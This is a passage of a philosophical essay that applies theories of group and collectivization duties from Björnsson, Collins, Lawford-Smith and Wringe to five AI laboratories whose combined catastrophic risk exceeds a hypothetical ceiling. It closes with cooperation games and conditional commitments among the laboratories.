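In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson proposes that a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and the group would be sure to do it, in a normal way, if its members cared as much as morality can demand. Caring about something here means being disposed to notice what affects it and to spend effort and resources on making it go better. A company can care in this sense whether or not it has feelings.

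The words "in a normal way" exclude lucky accidents. Björnsson describes a doctor who reasonably but wrongly believes she has information that would relieve a former patient's pain. If she cared enough, she would walk to the ward to deliver it, and while she was away a colleague would answer the patient's call and give the right information. Her concern would lead to the patient's relief only by luck, so she has no obligation to bring that relief about.

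Suppose the five laboratories all cared enough about the danger. They would notice that their 1% limits did not keep the total under 2%, compare estimates, look for a fair plan and accept some loss of income. In the example, where a plan is available and the risks are known, this would very probably bring the total down. If so, the excess exists because the laboratories do not care enough, and on this view they share an obligation to remove it.

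Real laboratories are a harder case, because five companies could care a great deal and still misjudge the risk. Björnsson thinks that where proper concern gives only a chance of success, people can be morally required at most to try. So the real companies may share an obligation to make a serious attempt to limit the total, but not an obligation to succeed.

This account doesn't require the members to act as a team. In one version of the lake story, each of the three thinks the fish are doomed but stops polluting anyway, to avoid taking part in the harm, and the fish survive. Björnsson thinks they have met their shared obligation. Five laboratories that each halved their risk for reasons of conscience, without speaking to each other, would also have met theirs. Coordination matters only because it is usually the most reliable way to meet the obligation.

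The view also explains obligations that a group meets without trying. If all the passengers on a small ferry moved to one side together, it would capsize. They plausibly have an obligation not to do this, even though they are all sitting down and none of them needs to organize anything. If the laboratories' total risk were only 0.5%, they would likewise have an obligation to stay under the ceiling, but they might not need to do anything to meet it.

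In one version of Björnsson's example, each of the three knows that the other two will refuse to stop, and that if she stops alone the fish will die sooner. Björnsson concludes that none of them has a duty to stop, and that each may even have a duty not to, but that together they still have an obligation to save the fish, because they would have done so if they had all cared enough. This reasoning fits a race between laboratories well. Each laboratory may be right that stopping alone would only help less careful competitors, and the five may still be failing in an obligation they share.

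On Schwenkenbecher's 2014 account, if one necessary member refuses and the group can no longer succeed, the others' duty to act jointly ends, and the member who refused is to blame. On Björnsson's account, the shared obligation remains. This seems better as a judgement on the whole industry, but it is less useful to a laboratory deciding what to do next, since the shared obligation may not give that laboratory a duty to contribute.

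### The duty to team up

Schmid also describes the order in which members should act. A passenger on the subway, for example, should turn to the others, suggest that they stop the attack, wait for a nod and then act with a partner, so nobody has to take the main risk until someone else has agreed to share it.

A laboratory could likewise propose a common limit and ask the others to signal that they are ready before it makes an expensive cut. When members can talk, this approach fits their situation better than the story of the red buttons, in which each person must act without knowing what the others will do.

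For Schmid, members also need joint attention, meaning they are aware of the problem together. If one passenger thinks another hasn't noticed the attack, the first step is to point it out. Five laboratories that each worried privately about the total risk would not have joint attention. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have come closer to it by saying publicly that safety depends on the whole industry.

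Schmid holds that members must see a failure as "ours". This is supposed to require more than each member knowing what they should do and observing that the others know it too, but it does not require a group mind. It is hard to tell what would show that five companies had this extra kind of knowledge. For the companies to have an obligation to start talking, it seems enough that each knows about the problem and knows that the others know.

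### Can rival companies act together?

All of this assumes that the laboratories can act together. Lawford-Smith (2015) argues in *What 'We'?* that it is a mistake to attribute obligations to uncoordinated groups. As Wringe explains in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, one of Lawford-Smith's arguments starts from the premise that anyone who has an obligation must be able to meet it. Being able to do something, in the relevant sense, means being able to try and being reasonably likely to succeed. Only agents can do that, so a group that is not an agent cannot have obligations.

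Wringe replies that people can be able to do something together without forming an agent. Suppose a boat is sinking near the shore. The crew could bring it ashore if only the non-swimmers were aboard, but the passengers who can swim have no time to set up a way of deciding as a group. If the swimmers stay aboard and the non-swimmers drown, the swimmers can hardly say that they could not have saved them, since they only had to jump out and swim.

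A decision procedure also does not guarantee that a group can act quickly. Björnsson, in criticizing Stephanie Collins, notes that strangers on a beach may form a human chain and rescue a swimmer within minutes, while some parliamentary procedures take years. But the strangers can see what to do. Whether the laboratories can act together depends partly on whether they could come to see what to do as well.

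The philosopher Felix Pinkert makes this more precise with an account of joint ability. As Wringe sets it out, people are immediately able to do something together if exactly one salient pattern of action would achieve it and each believes her own part is needed. They have a mediated ability if they are immediately able to take some step that would make them immediately able to reach the goal, and the relevant members believe it would. Longer chains of steps can also count as mediated ability.

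The five laboratories do not have the immediate ability to meet the ceiling, because several plans would work and none stands out. Having all five stop is a simple plan, but only three need to stop, so no laboratory would have to believe that its own part was needed.

The laboratories do seem to have a longer route to acting together. They could meet, share estimates, agree on a ceiling, choose a plan and arrange a way to check that everyone was following it. Most of these steps are within their power. Once they were done, there would be one obvious pattern of action, and each laboratory would know its part.

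Secrecy makes several of these steps harder. A useful estimate of the risk may require details about systems that a company wants to hide from its competitors. Confirming that another company has halved its risk may also be difficult, since risk can't be measured directly. Checking that a company had stopped releasing new systems would probably be easier. An outside assessor could see each company's information and report only the total, but the companies would have to trust the assessor.

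Mistrust is a problem because a plan may need everyone to comply. Suppose a laboratory is 80% sure that each of the other four will keep a promise to halve its risk, and treats their choices as independent. The chance that all four will do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the laboratory is instead one of three that have agreed to stop, it depends on two others, and the chance that both stop is 64%. The plan's chance of working could be lower than that, because the remaining two laboratories might increase their risk.

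Lawford-Smith discusses German soldiers in 1940, who might have stopped Hitler if they had all acted but had good reason to distrust each other. She thinks they were unable to organize a coup. Wringe thinks they may have been able to organize one in the plural sense, and that the danger of betrayal could explain why they had no obligation to try. A soldier who approached the wrong comrade might have died for it. Apart from possible legal trouble, a laboratory risks much less by suggesting talks to an unwilling rival. The companies' attempts to coordinate in 2026 are better evidence than either example of how far mistrust prevents coordination.

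Wringe also rejects Pinkert's requirement that members believe the steps will work. Rescuers might save a whole drowning crew one person at a time, with no idea at the start that they could save everyone. If their success was not luck, they were able to do it all along. The requirement would also let people reduce a group's obligations by spreading pessimism. A laboratory could end the obligation to coordinate by convincing everyone that coordination was hopeless.

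A laboratory should not be able to hide its risk estimates and then plead that nobody knows enough to coordinate. Schwenkenbecher thinks a group can become able to act jointly by sharing information about its goal and each member's part in it. A laboratory has a better claim to be unable to coordinate if sharing the information would help criminals build weapons.

### One obligation or five

A joint obligation is easier to accept than one held by the group itself, because the laboratories that hold it are all agents. Like the group view, the joint view explains why each laboratory should care about plans it can't carry out alone, and it faces the same doubt about whether that explanation is needed.

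The motorcyclist's case makes a joint duty attractive because one person's effort does nothing unless enough others help. But a laboratory that reduces its own risk does some good even if the others do not. If all five laboratories reduce their risk from 0.8% to 0.4%, their individual reductions account for the entire fall in the total. A critic could therefore describe the failure to meet the ceiling as five separate failures to reduce risk.

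Someone who believes in joint obligations can reply that the right limit for each laboratory depends on the plan, since two could stay at 0.8% if the other three stopped. Each laboratory's duty therefore depends on what they ought to do together. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a laboratory can work out its duties in isolation, but it is less effective against someone who says that each laboratory has its own duty to take account of the others and offer to cooperate.

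Schwenkenbecher objects that a duty to collaborate cannot belong to one agent, because no agent controls whether others join in. But a laboratory controls whether it offers to cooperate, answers others' offers and keeps its side of an agreement. Schwenkenbecher could still say that duties to act in these ways leave out the most important thing, reducing the risk.

The joint view also has trouble if the laboratories never agree on a plan. Its defenders can say that the laboratories jointly failed to meet the ceiling and that some of them failed to help choose a plan. But the defenders must add a rule for dividing the burden before they can say which three laboratories should have stopped, or whether all five should have halved their risk.

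## The view that only agents can have obligations

Someone who rejects the joint view, and sees five separate failures instead of one shared failure, can argue that only something that can make decisions can have obligations, and that the five laboratories cannot make decisions as a group. Stephanie Collins and Holly Lawford-Smith have both defended versions of this argument, but neither thinks it excuses the members of such groups. Each laboratory can make its own decisions, so each can have obligations, and these may include an obligation to work with its competitors.

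### The agency argument

Suppose someone writes a letter to "the five laboratories", telling them to keep the total risk under 2%. Each company's board can decide only what its own company will do, so it is hard to see how the five as a group could follow the instruction.

The argument has four steps:

1. An obligation must be able to guide the decisions of whoever has it.
2. A group can make decisions of its own only if it has a procedure for making them.
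3. An unorganized group has no such procedure.
4. So an unorganized group cannot have an obligation.

The first step depends on what obligations are for. In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the opening chapter of a book on group duties, Collins describes a duty as something for an agent to take into account when deciding what to do. Blame does not have this role. So even if Held was right to blame the subway passengers as a group, Collins would not conclude that the group had a duty.

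*Precis of Group Duties*, Collins's summary of the book, contains a further argument for the first step, based on the difference between fulfilling a duty and merely behaving as the duty requires. An agent that fulfils a duty deserves moral credit, and it deserves credit only if it acted for the reasons that made the action right. Acting for those reasons involves making a decision. Anything that can have duties must be able to fulfil at least one, so it must be able to make decisions.

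In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins notes that a table in the right place reliably harms nobody, and a well-trained dog is reliably gentle. Both meet the standard that a duty not to hurt people would set, but neither has such a duty. Collins thinks the best explanation is that tables and dogs cannot decide to do something because it is right. She accepts that this is not conclusive, since people can always dispute which explanation is best.

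The same distinction applies to the laboratories. If a shortage of computer chips slowed all five and brought their total risk under 2%, nobody would deserve credit. If each laboratory instead halved its own risk out of conscience, each would deserve credit for its decision. But the five would not have decided anything as a group, so on Collins's view the group would deserve no further credit and would have had no duty to fulfill.

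Wringe and Lawford-Smith disagreed about whether an unorganized group can do anything. According to Björnsson, Collins used to deny that it can. She now accepts that such groups often have abilities, but thinks this is beside the point, because the weather can produce outcomes too. On this view, the five laboratories may be able to bring the total under 2% and still not be the kind of thing that can have a duty to do so. This makes her argument harder to answer, because it no longer depends on whether the swimmers on Wringe's sinking boat could have saved the others.

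### Three kinds of group

In *Group Duties*, Collins (2019) divides all groups into three kinds, according to whether their members share a goal and a way of making decisions.

| Kind of group | What the members share | Example | Can the group have duties? | How a member should reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Neither a common goal nor a procedure for deciding | The people in a pub | No | Do the best it can, given what it expects the others to do |
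| Coalition | A goal that each knows the others hold, and a readiness to work together for it | Environmentalists | No | Presume that the others will do their parts, and do its own |
| Collective | A procedure for making decisions as a group | A state or a company | Yes | Use its role in the group to help the group do its duty |

Collins uses "collective" to mean roughly a group agent. Each laboratory is a collective, and her scheme does not rule out a larger group whose members are themselves collectives.

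The laboratories taken together are harder to classify. Two tennis players who both want to win their match share the goal of playing tennis, but not the goal of winning, since each wants a different person to win. Similarly, if each laboratory wants to be the first to build some powerful system, their goals conflict. Collins makes a similar point about bankers, each of whom might want only their own bank to survive.

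But the laboratories presumably all want AI not to cause a catastrophe. People can share a goal that none of them is thinking about, just as everyone in a café wants no bomb to go off there. To be a coalition, though, the laboratories must also be disposed to work with each other towards the goal, and each may doubt that the others are. They also have no agreed ceiling on the total risk. They are therefore probably a combination when it comes to keeping the total under 2%, and at most a loose coalition when it comes to avoiding catastrophe in general.

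AI developers could also be a coalition for some other purpose. Collins counts the oil lobby as one, and AI companies that pressed governments for lenient rules would be similar. In a coalition whose goal is not moral, each member should presume that the others will keep pursuing that goal, and then do the best it can for the morally important outcome. So a laboratory should not assume that its rivals will help reduce risk just because they have been good lobbying partners.

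The five laboratories could fairly easily become a collective. Three friends at a beach who talk until they agree where to have lunch count as one, and so might companies that fix prices together. Collins has argued, against Erskine, that coalitions of the willing can be collectives too. The conditions are that the members are committed to following the group's decisions, have a say in them, and act for the group when they carry them out. Through regular talks, the laboratories could meet these conditions without a treaty or a headquarters. They would then have duties as a group, and each company's duty would be to use the talks to get the group to fulfill them.

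What a laboratory should expect from cutting its own risk depends on whether it belongs to a coalition or a combination. Suppose all five laboratories are meant to halve their risk. In a coalition, each presumes that the other four will do so, and its own cut then takes the total from 2.4% to just under 2%. In a combination, a laboratory that expects the others to carry on as before can only reduce the total from 3.9% to 3.5%. It might do more good by persuading the others to cut their risk, and Collins says this is often the right conclusion for a member of a combination.

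Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, finds this classification too rigid. She describes a trail ride on which she and another rider stopped to help a friend who had fallen badly. She thinks that what the people involved can know about their situation matters more than what kind of group they are. Collins replies that one has to ask which agents exist before asking what they know. For the laboratories, this would affect whether a joint body or each company alone should collect risk estimates. But Collins admits she is unsure how to classify the riders, and companies that meet occasionally would be at least as hard to classify.

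### Turning one duty into five

If Collins is right, "the laboratories must keep the total under 2%" is strictly a mistake, because it assigns a duty to a group that cannot have one. She thinks such statements should be reinterpreted as claims about the members. On this reading, each laboratory has a coordination duty to act in response to the others so that the needed result comes about.

Sometimes the best way to get the result is to form a group that can decide and act. The coordination duty is then a collectivization duty, meaning a duty to take steps towards forming such a group. At other times the members can simply respond to each other. If one laboratory delayed a risky release and the others did the same, they might reduce the total risk without forming such a group.

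Megs Gendreau (2020), reviewing *Group Duties*, stresses that this does not excuse the members, who have to pay attention to each other as well as to the problem. Gendreau adds that members of an unorganized group have these duties only when no other group is better able to meet the moral demand. For AI, that other group could be a government.

### Lawford-Smith's "we"

Lawford-Smith is more worried about people who want to know what to do. She imagines three friends who come across a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two of them dislike the driver and refuse to help. It would be good if all three pushed, and if the other two were pushing, the third should too. But it doesn't follow that the third friend should push alone, which would have no effect. Telling her that "we" ought to move the car would not help her decide what to do.

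She accepts that "we ought to" is sometimes harmless shorthand for "each of us ought to". One case is when every contribution is necessary. If a supermarket will stop supplying plastic bags only if no customer complains, each customer who wants the change should keep quiet. Another is when every contribution helps, as with donations for mosquito nets, where each donation pays for a few more nets.

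When each laboratory's cut lowers the total risk from AI, reducing that risk is like paying for mosquito nets, where each contribution helps on its own. "The laboratories ought to reduce their risk" can then simply mean that each ought to reduce its own. Keeping total risk under the ceiling is more like moving the car, which no one can do alone. The same is true of any cut that would only send customers to a less careful rival, since one laboratory acting alone would not lower the total.

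Lawford-Smith also considers groups that have already caused harm. A hundred people drop litter into a small lake on a hundred consecutive days, each with good reason to think that nobody else is doing it, and the fish die. She denies that the hundred are responsible as a group, because she thinks that nobody can be responsible for doing something unless they had an obligation not to do it, and only the individuals could have had obligations. Each is responsible for littering, and she accepts that blame for a hundred acts of littering may not add up to blame for killing the fish.

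The five companies know about each other, so they cannot plead ignorance as the litterers can. Each company is therefore easier to criticize individually, since it could have foreseen their combined effect and tried to do something about it. But this does not answer Lawford-Smith's question about what, besides the five companies, could have had the obligation.

She offers two alternatives to talking about what "we" ought to do. One is for people to become more ready to coordinate without an organization. She imagines prisoners in a labour camp who cannot communicate but are all prepared to die for freedom. When one of them disobeys an order, the rest recognize their chance and join in. This can work when everyone wants the same thing and knows what to do.

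The other alternative is to form groups in advance, with procedures for giving each member a role. Lawford-Smith thinks this is slightly more reliable, because the roles are often not obvious. The laboratories' roles probably are not. A company might match a rival's delay without prior agreement, but five competitors are unlikely to work out by watching each other which three of them should stop. Once they had a procedure, the group could take on an obligation of its own and divide up the work.

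She admits that this may fail even if everyone is willing, because the members may not agree on the aims, the roles or who should lead. She also accepts that if an unorganized group fails to prevent some suffering, people can regret the suffering but should not call it "avoidable", because no agent had control over it.

This is hard to accept in the example. The excess risk would have disappeared if three laboratories had stopped, so most people would call it avoidable. Collins's later version of the view handles the example better. Because she accepts that unorganized groups can have abilities, she can say that the five laboratories were able to avoid the excess risk while denying that they had a duty to do so as a group.

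### Can an obligation guide someone else?

Wringe divides the agency argument into two premises. The first is that only groups with a certain internal structure can act collectively. The second is that only groups that can act collectively can have obligations. Wringe doubts the first because philosophers disagree about what collective action requires, and on Christopher Kutz's "minimalist" account it requires no formal structure.

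Wringe's answer to the second premise matters more, because Collins could give up the first and still say that the group cannot decide. In an earlier paper, *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), Wringe accepts that an obligation must be addressable to some agent, but denies that this agent must be the one that has it. On this view, a letter to "the five laboratories" can describe a real obligation of the group. The five boards read the letter, and it requires something of each of them.

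Schwenkenbecher objects that this confuses the group's duty to do something with the members' duty to get the group organized. Wringe replies that these duties are different, but the first is the reason for the second. People show this when they explain someone's duty by citing what the group ought to do.

Collins answers a similar proposal from Olle Blomberg with the example of a dog's owner. The owner could think about what the dog ought to do from the dog's point of view, and let this guide the owner's own decisions, but the dog would still have no duty. So even if thinking about what a group ought to do guides somebody's decisions, that does not show that the group has an obligation. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the laboratories are members of the group in question, while the owner is not part of the dog. But it still shows that Wringe needs another reason to say that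 the obligation belongs to the five laboratories together. The main one is the argument that rights need an obligation-bearer of last resort.

Wringe also suggests that an unorganized group might be a potential agent, able to do whatever it could do if it were organized. Collins replies that a group must already have a way of making decisions before it can have duties. On Collins's view, the laboratories could avoid having a duty as a group by never organizing. They would gain little, because each laboratory could still have a duty to help the group organize.

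### Björnsson's two objections

Björnsson attacks both the claim that a group needs a procedure before it can have duties and the reinterpretation that Collins builds on it.

His first objection is about decisions. Fara is destitute through no fault of her own. When a stranger leaves a wallet on the seat next to her, she makes sure that its owner gets it back and never considers keeping it. She seems to have fulfilled her duty not to steal, and to deserve credit for it, but she did not, in any ordinary sense, decide not to steal.

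Collins could say that Fara made a decision without being aware of it. Björnsson thinks this would undermine the rest of Collins's argument. Strangers who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer make a series of small choices, each in response to the swimmer's need and to what their neighbours are doing. If an unconscious process in Fara's mind counts as a decision, it is hard to see why these choices together do not count as a decision by the strangers.

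Collins replies that Fara deserves moral credit only if she made a relevant decision at some point, perhaps years ago when she decided what kind of person to be. If she never did, people can admire her but should not give her moral credit. The strangers on the beach cannot make a decision as a group, because a decision has to fit into a set of beliefs and intentions, and the group has none.

This reply works quite well for companies. A laboratory might run a safety test before every release out of routine, without anyone deciding to on the day. The laboratory can still deserve credit, because it once decided to adopt the routine. The five laboratories together never made such a decision. Still, someone who already believes in group obligations may not accept that credit must depend on an earlier decision by the group itself, rather than by its members.

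Björnsson thinks Collins might do better with a different argument. An obligation may require its bearer to respond to the reasons behind it, and when strangers rescue a swimmer, it is unclear whether the group responds or only its members do. For the group to respond, its members might need to be committed to each other roughly as a procedure requires. He is therefore open to the idea that basic duties belong only to unified agents, and that other groups' duties derive from those of their members.

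His second objection is to the reinterpretation. If "the five ought to keep the total under 2%" means that each has a coordination duty, then the statement is true whenever they have those duties. The group then has a duty in that sense, so it would be odd to insist that it has none. The coordination duties also depend on facts about the group, including what its members can achieve together and how much achieving it matters.

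Collins answers that she is replacing what the speaker meant rather than explaining it. An astronomer can similarly say what is true in "the sun is rising" without accepting that the sun moves around the Earth. Her position is consistent, but it makes the dispute look smaller. Both philosophers accept that there are important facts about what the five could do together, and they disagree about whether to call one of these facts a duty of the group.

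Björnsson also gives two cases in which he thinks the reinterpretation is wrong. In one, the passengers seated on the ferry ought not to capsize it, although none of them needs to coordinate with anyone. Collins says that each passenger does have a coordination duty and performs it by sitting still. This seems strained, because a passenger could sit still without thinking about the others.

In the other case, a swimmer will drown unless you, Kim and Jo all help. Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, but you have no evidence that they would refuse or that the three of you could manage the rescue. Björnsson thinks that the three of you have a duty to save the swimmer, but that you have no duty to signal your willingness, because signalling would change nothing. If you later learned the facts, it would be odd to regret not having signalled. Collins replies that you do have this duty if signalling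 is no burden at all. She thinks there is some value in the others knowing that the failure is theirs alone.

### What depends on the dispute

Lawford-Smith and Collins think the good that the members could do together is enough to explain their duties, without the group obligation that Wringe adds. This seems right for the five laboratories. If a company already accepts that they could make a catastrophe less likely by working together, the claim that the group ought to act gives it no obvious further reason to approach its competitors.

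Blomberg has a better case for group duties in situations like Hi-Lo, where two people must choose between a good plan and a better one without talking. He thinks each ought to do their part in the better plan because they ought to carry it out together. Collins thinks it is enough for each to presume that the other knows which plan is better. The laboratories do not have to settle this disagreement, because they can talk before choosing a plan.

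Lawford-Smith says that she and Wringe agree on the outcome and disagree only about how to reach it. But their accounts can still differ on what a laboratory should do in an unusual case. Suppose four of the five laboratories have permanently refused to reduce their risk. The fifth could halve its own risk, losing almost nothing, by cancelling a system it had planned to give away. The other four would replace that system with similar ones, so the total risk would stay at about 3.9%.

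- On Wringe's view, halving its risk is the fifth laboratory's part in a plan that would meet the group's obligation, so it has some duty to do so even though the others will not. The duty is weak, but there is almost nothing to outweigh it, so the laboratory should cancel the system.
- On Collins's view, cancelling would bring the ceiling no closer, so the laboratory has no coordination duty to cancel. If it can say for free that it is willing to cut back alongside the others, it should.
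- On Björnsson's view, the five are still failing in an obligation that they share, but the fifth has no duty either to cancel or to signal.

*Distributing Collective Obligation* is probably closer to Wringe here, since it denies that reasonably believing others will not do their part is a good enough excuse. But Collins's instruction seems more sensible than Wringe's, because cancelling the system would not make anyone safer.

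A real laboratory is unlikely to face this choice. If its cut lowered the total, all three views would allow for an ordinary duty to make it. If the others might still change their minds, all three would generally favour trying to persuade them. If the cut were expensive, the expense would probably outweigh Wringe's weak duty.

The accounts differ more about what the laboratories owe if coordination fails. Suppose all five meet, share their estimates and negotiate in good faith, but cannot agree on who should cut back, so the total stays at 3.9%. They may have done everything their coordination duties required, but if the group had an obligation to keep the total under 2%, that obligation has not been met.

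Whether the five had a group obligation or only coordination duties could matter afterwards, because Collins thinks that a breach of duty can call for an apology or compensation even when nobody is to blame. Her example is someone who pours poison into a friend's glass, reasonably believing that it is gin. If the five had a group obligation, they might likewise owe something to the people they had endangered, even if they had negotiated sincerely. They would not owe this if they had only coordination duties.

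Collins also thinks that other people may sometimes force an agent to do its duty. If the laboratories had a duty to meet the ceiling, this could justify a government in making them meet it, whereas duties to coordinate could justify only making them negotiate, not making them succeed. A government would also have other grounds for limiting the risk, such as protecting the public.

Someone who rejects group obligations can still criticize the five companies after the talks fail, but would have to base that criticism on each company's own duty not to endanger people.

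## What the duty to start coordination requires of one laboratory

All three accounts give each laboratory a duty to initiate coordination when nobody else has. On Wringe's account this duty comes from the group's own obligation, on Schwenkenbecher's from an obligation that the laboratories share or could come to share, and on Collins's simply from the good that they could do together.

A laboratory that accepted any of these accounts would normally have to contact the other four, but it would still need to know what to offer them. In *Und was ist meine Rolle* ("And what is my role?"), Schulz treats working out what one agent ought to do, given what several ought to do together, as a separate problem. Rettig (2023) proposes a test for this step in *Complex Collective Duties & Action-Guidance*: a duty can guide an agent only if the agent can tell what type of action to take.

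A duty to keep the total risk under 2% fails this test for a single laboratory, because it could mean stopping, halving its risk, or carrying on while three others stop, whereas a duty to offer the other four a common limit passes. Rettig's examples involve enormous groups, such as all humanity having a duty to end poverty, but five companies without a plan have the same difficulty.

### When a laboratory has the duty

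Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, introduced the collectivization duty for cases where only an organized group could do something morally desirable and no such group exists. Once the members have formed one, the group itself has the duty to act. Four conditions for duties of this kind can be put together from Collins's work:

1. **Need.** Something morally important is at stake.
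2. **No better-placed agent.** Nobody outside the group is better able to deal with it.
3. **A reasonable chance of success.** If enough members took the right steps, they would reliably produce the result or form a body that could.
4. **Bearable cost.** The steps do not cost a member more than morality can ask of it.

If all four conditions hold, each member has a duty to work with the others towards the result, or towards forming the body. The first three follow the account in *Group Duties*. The fourth, a limit on burden, is adapted from *The scope of dependence-based duties*, where Collins applies it to agents acting alone.

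The need for coordination is clear in the example because the total risk, 3.9%, exceeds the 2% ceiling. A real laboratory doesn't know the total. Kahn (2023) says in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* that the first step in meeting a collectivization duty is to investigate the situation and compare ways of dealing with it. So a laboratory that is unsure whether coordination is needed should start by finding out.

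If a government is better placed to start coordination, a laboratory should still act, but in a different way. Kahn thinks people can meet their collectivization duties by reforming an existing institution or putting pressure on a government, as well as by founding something new. Microsoft did something like this when it called for facial recognition rules that would make every company invest in safeguards, since a company that was alone in paying for them might not recover the expense.

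As Björnsson explains, the success condition in Collins's account of coordination duties concerns what the group could achieve if its members took part, not how likely one member is to persuade the rest. A laboratory that is 90% sure a rival will refuse could therefore still have a duty to ask. This is reasonable because asking takes little effort, but the chance that the others will respond should surely count when a step demands much more.

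Opening talks is far less demanding than cutting risk, so a laboratory has less reason to object to the burden at the start. Collins also questions whether organizations can object to burdens at all. In a talk summarized in University College Dublin's *Paper abstracts* (2019), she argues that a duty is too demanding for an organization only if the organization's own procedures rule it out, meaning that the organization is unable to fulfil it. If she is right, a laboratory could not refuse to negotiate merely because it would lose money. But its employees and investors would bear the loss, and as people, they can object to it.

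### Why nobody moves

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) is an early analysis of AI safety as a collective action problem between companies. In such a problem, all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

Suppose being first to build a system is worth a lot, and one company spends less on safety to move faster. The others are now more likely to lose, so they spend less too. They may all end up in the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. In this analysis, cooperating means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the companies can still compete on everything else.

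The argument assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that this may be false, since companies that enter a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes.

They describe the problem as a game between two companies. In the version below, two laboratories each decide whether to halve their risk. The invented figures show how good each outcome is for the first laboratory, with zero if neither does.

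| | Rival cuts | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cuts | 10 | −5 |
| Laboratory carries on | 12 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability the laboratory gives to its rival cutting. Cutting is then worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, and carrying on is worth 12*p*. Cutting is worth more only if *p* is greater than 5/3, which is impossible. So the laboratory does better by carrying on, however much it trusts its rival.

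If the laboratory gained only 8 by carrying on while its rival cut, it would do better to cut whenever *p* was above 5/7, or about 71%, so enough trust would solve the problem.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. A single laboratory has some influence over each, but much more over some than others.

| Factor | What it means | What one laboratory can do |
|---|---|---|
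| High trust | Each expects the others to cooperate | Give evidence of its own plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | Cooperation by all is worth a lot (the 10) | Offer joint safety research, if others will take part |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone loses little (the −5) | Make its cut conditional, so that it does not cut alone |
| Low advantage | Exploiting others' cooperation gains little (the 12) | Accept a penalty for cheating, which affects only its own gain |
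| Shared downside | Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates (the 0) | Publish evidence of the danger |

The values in the game are what each company expects, so a laboratory can influence a rival by correcting a false belief as well as by changing the facts. Changes in trust also tend to reinforce themselves, because a company that sees another's trust in it rise or fall has reason to respond in kind.

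### Six steps

Collins, as quoted by Björnsson, defines one agent as responsive to another if it acts on the other "with a view to" the other responding to its own reasons or duties. A laboratory therefore has to try to get its rivals to do what they ought to do, not just watch them and adjust.

For one laboratory, this comes to roughly six steps.

| Step | What it costs | When the laboratory has done it |
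|---|---|---|
| State the total risk as it sees it | Awkward questions from customers and regulators | It has published a figure or range for the whole industry, with reasons |
| Disclose what the others need to know | Some secrecy | The others can check its estimate of its own share |
| Propose terms | Staff time, and rivals learn what it would accept | The others have a text they could sign |
| Make a conditional commitment | Little until the others join, then the full cost of the cut | It has signed, and it keeps its word if the condition is met |
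| Accept verification | Access for outsiders | The others have good reason to believe it is complying |
| Join what others propose | Its own preferred terms | It has signed, or has explained its refusal and made a counter-offer |

The laboratory should state the total risk, because a company that reports only its own 0.8% gives the others no reason to think anything is wrong. Its chief executive could do this in a public essay. It matters more that the statement is accurate than that it causes alarm. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, by LaCroix and Mohseni, presents a mathematical model of cooperation on responsible AI research in which the prospects for cooperation depend on both the probability and the size of the harm that would follow if it failed. A laboratory that exaggerated either might get a quick response, but its rivals would have less reason to believe its next estimate.

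Askell and colleagues add that cooperation often cannot begin until the parties know that they share a concern. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that when individuals could do more good together than the total they could do separately, they have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Such signals could turn the laboratories from what Collins calls a combination into a coalition. *The Tripartite Model* holds that, other things being equal, members' duties to coordinate are more likely to produce good results in a coalition than in a combination.

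Askell and colleagues do not want companies to publish private data or systems that criminals could easily misuse. They suggest that companies explain how they decide on releases, let outsiders visit, and pay people to find flaws. They also recommend disclosing information in stages. A laboratory could reveal how it tests for one danger, wait for a rival to do the same, and then reveal more, so that it never risks much at once.

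A laboratory should propose short terms. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that combining many proposals may make each less likely to succeed. If a laboratory bundled a limit on catastrophic risk with its views on copyright and export rules, a rival could refuse the whole package because of one clause.

In the example, a laboratory should accept any fair plan that meets the ceiling, even if it would have preferred another. This last step is easy to neglect because a company that dislikes a rival's proposal can always publish a better one. If all five companies do that, they will not reach an agreement.

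A laboratory may never completely fulfil its duty to initiate coordination, even after it has finished drafting a text. Collins, in *Duties and Poverty*, describes imperfect duties as ones that leave some choice about how to act and that nobody ever finally fulfils. The duty to initiate is similar in some ways. A laboratory can choose whom to call first and what to offer, but it can't send one letter and consider the duty fulfilled for the next five years.

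### A promise that waits for the others

The conditional commitment removes much of the danger of going first. Suppose each laboratory signs this undertaking: "We will limit our added risk to 0.4% over the next five years, starting on the day when all five laboratories have signed."

After each of the first four signatures, all five laboratories carry on at 0.8%, and the total stays at 3.9%. When the fifth laboratory signs, all five have to cut at once, and the total falls to just under 2%.

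In the two-laboratory game, signing is worth 10 if the rival also signs and zero if it doesn't, while refusing is worth zero either way. So the laboratory can't do worse by signing, and it does better if its rival signs too. This holds even in the version of the game where no amount of trust made cutting worthwhile, because the laboratory can no longer lose 5 by cutting alone, and its rival can no longer gain 12 when that happens.

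Cutting first and hoping the others follow would be much riskier than making a conditional commitment. Even a laboratory that was 80% sure of each of the other four would more likely than not be left with at least one holdout. If its commitment were conditional, it would then carry on as before.

Each laboratory's promise to cut has to depend on the others having signed, not on their having already cut. If each promised to cut only after the others had, all five could keep their promises forever without anyone cutting.

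The condition also has to be one that outsiders can easily check, such as whether five developers have signed. OpenAI made a kind of conditional commitment in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quote. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But people could disagree about whether a rival was value-aligned or close to success, and a competitor could not easily tell when it was entitled to the help.

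An agreement that needs every laboratory's signature gives each one a veto. Kahn's discussion of restraint suggests a way around this. She argues against principles that ask for only the smallest sufficient sacrifice, because they fail if a single person doesn't comply. It is better to ask for more and allow for some people not complying.

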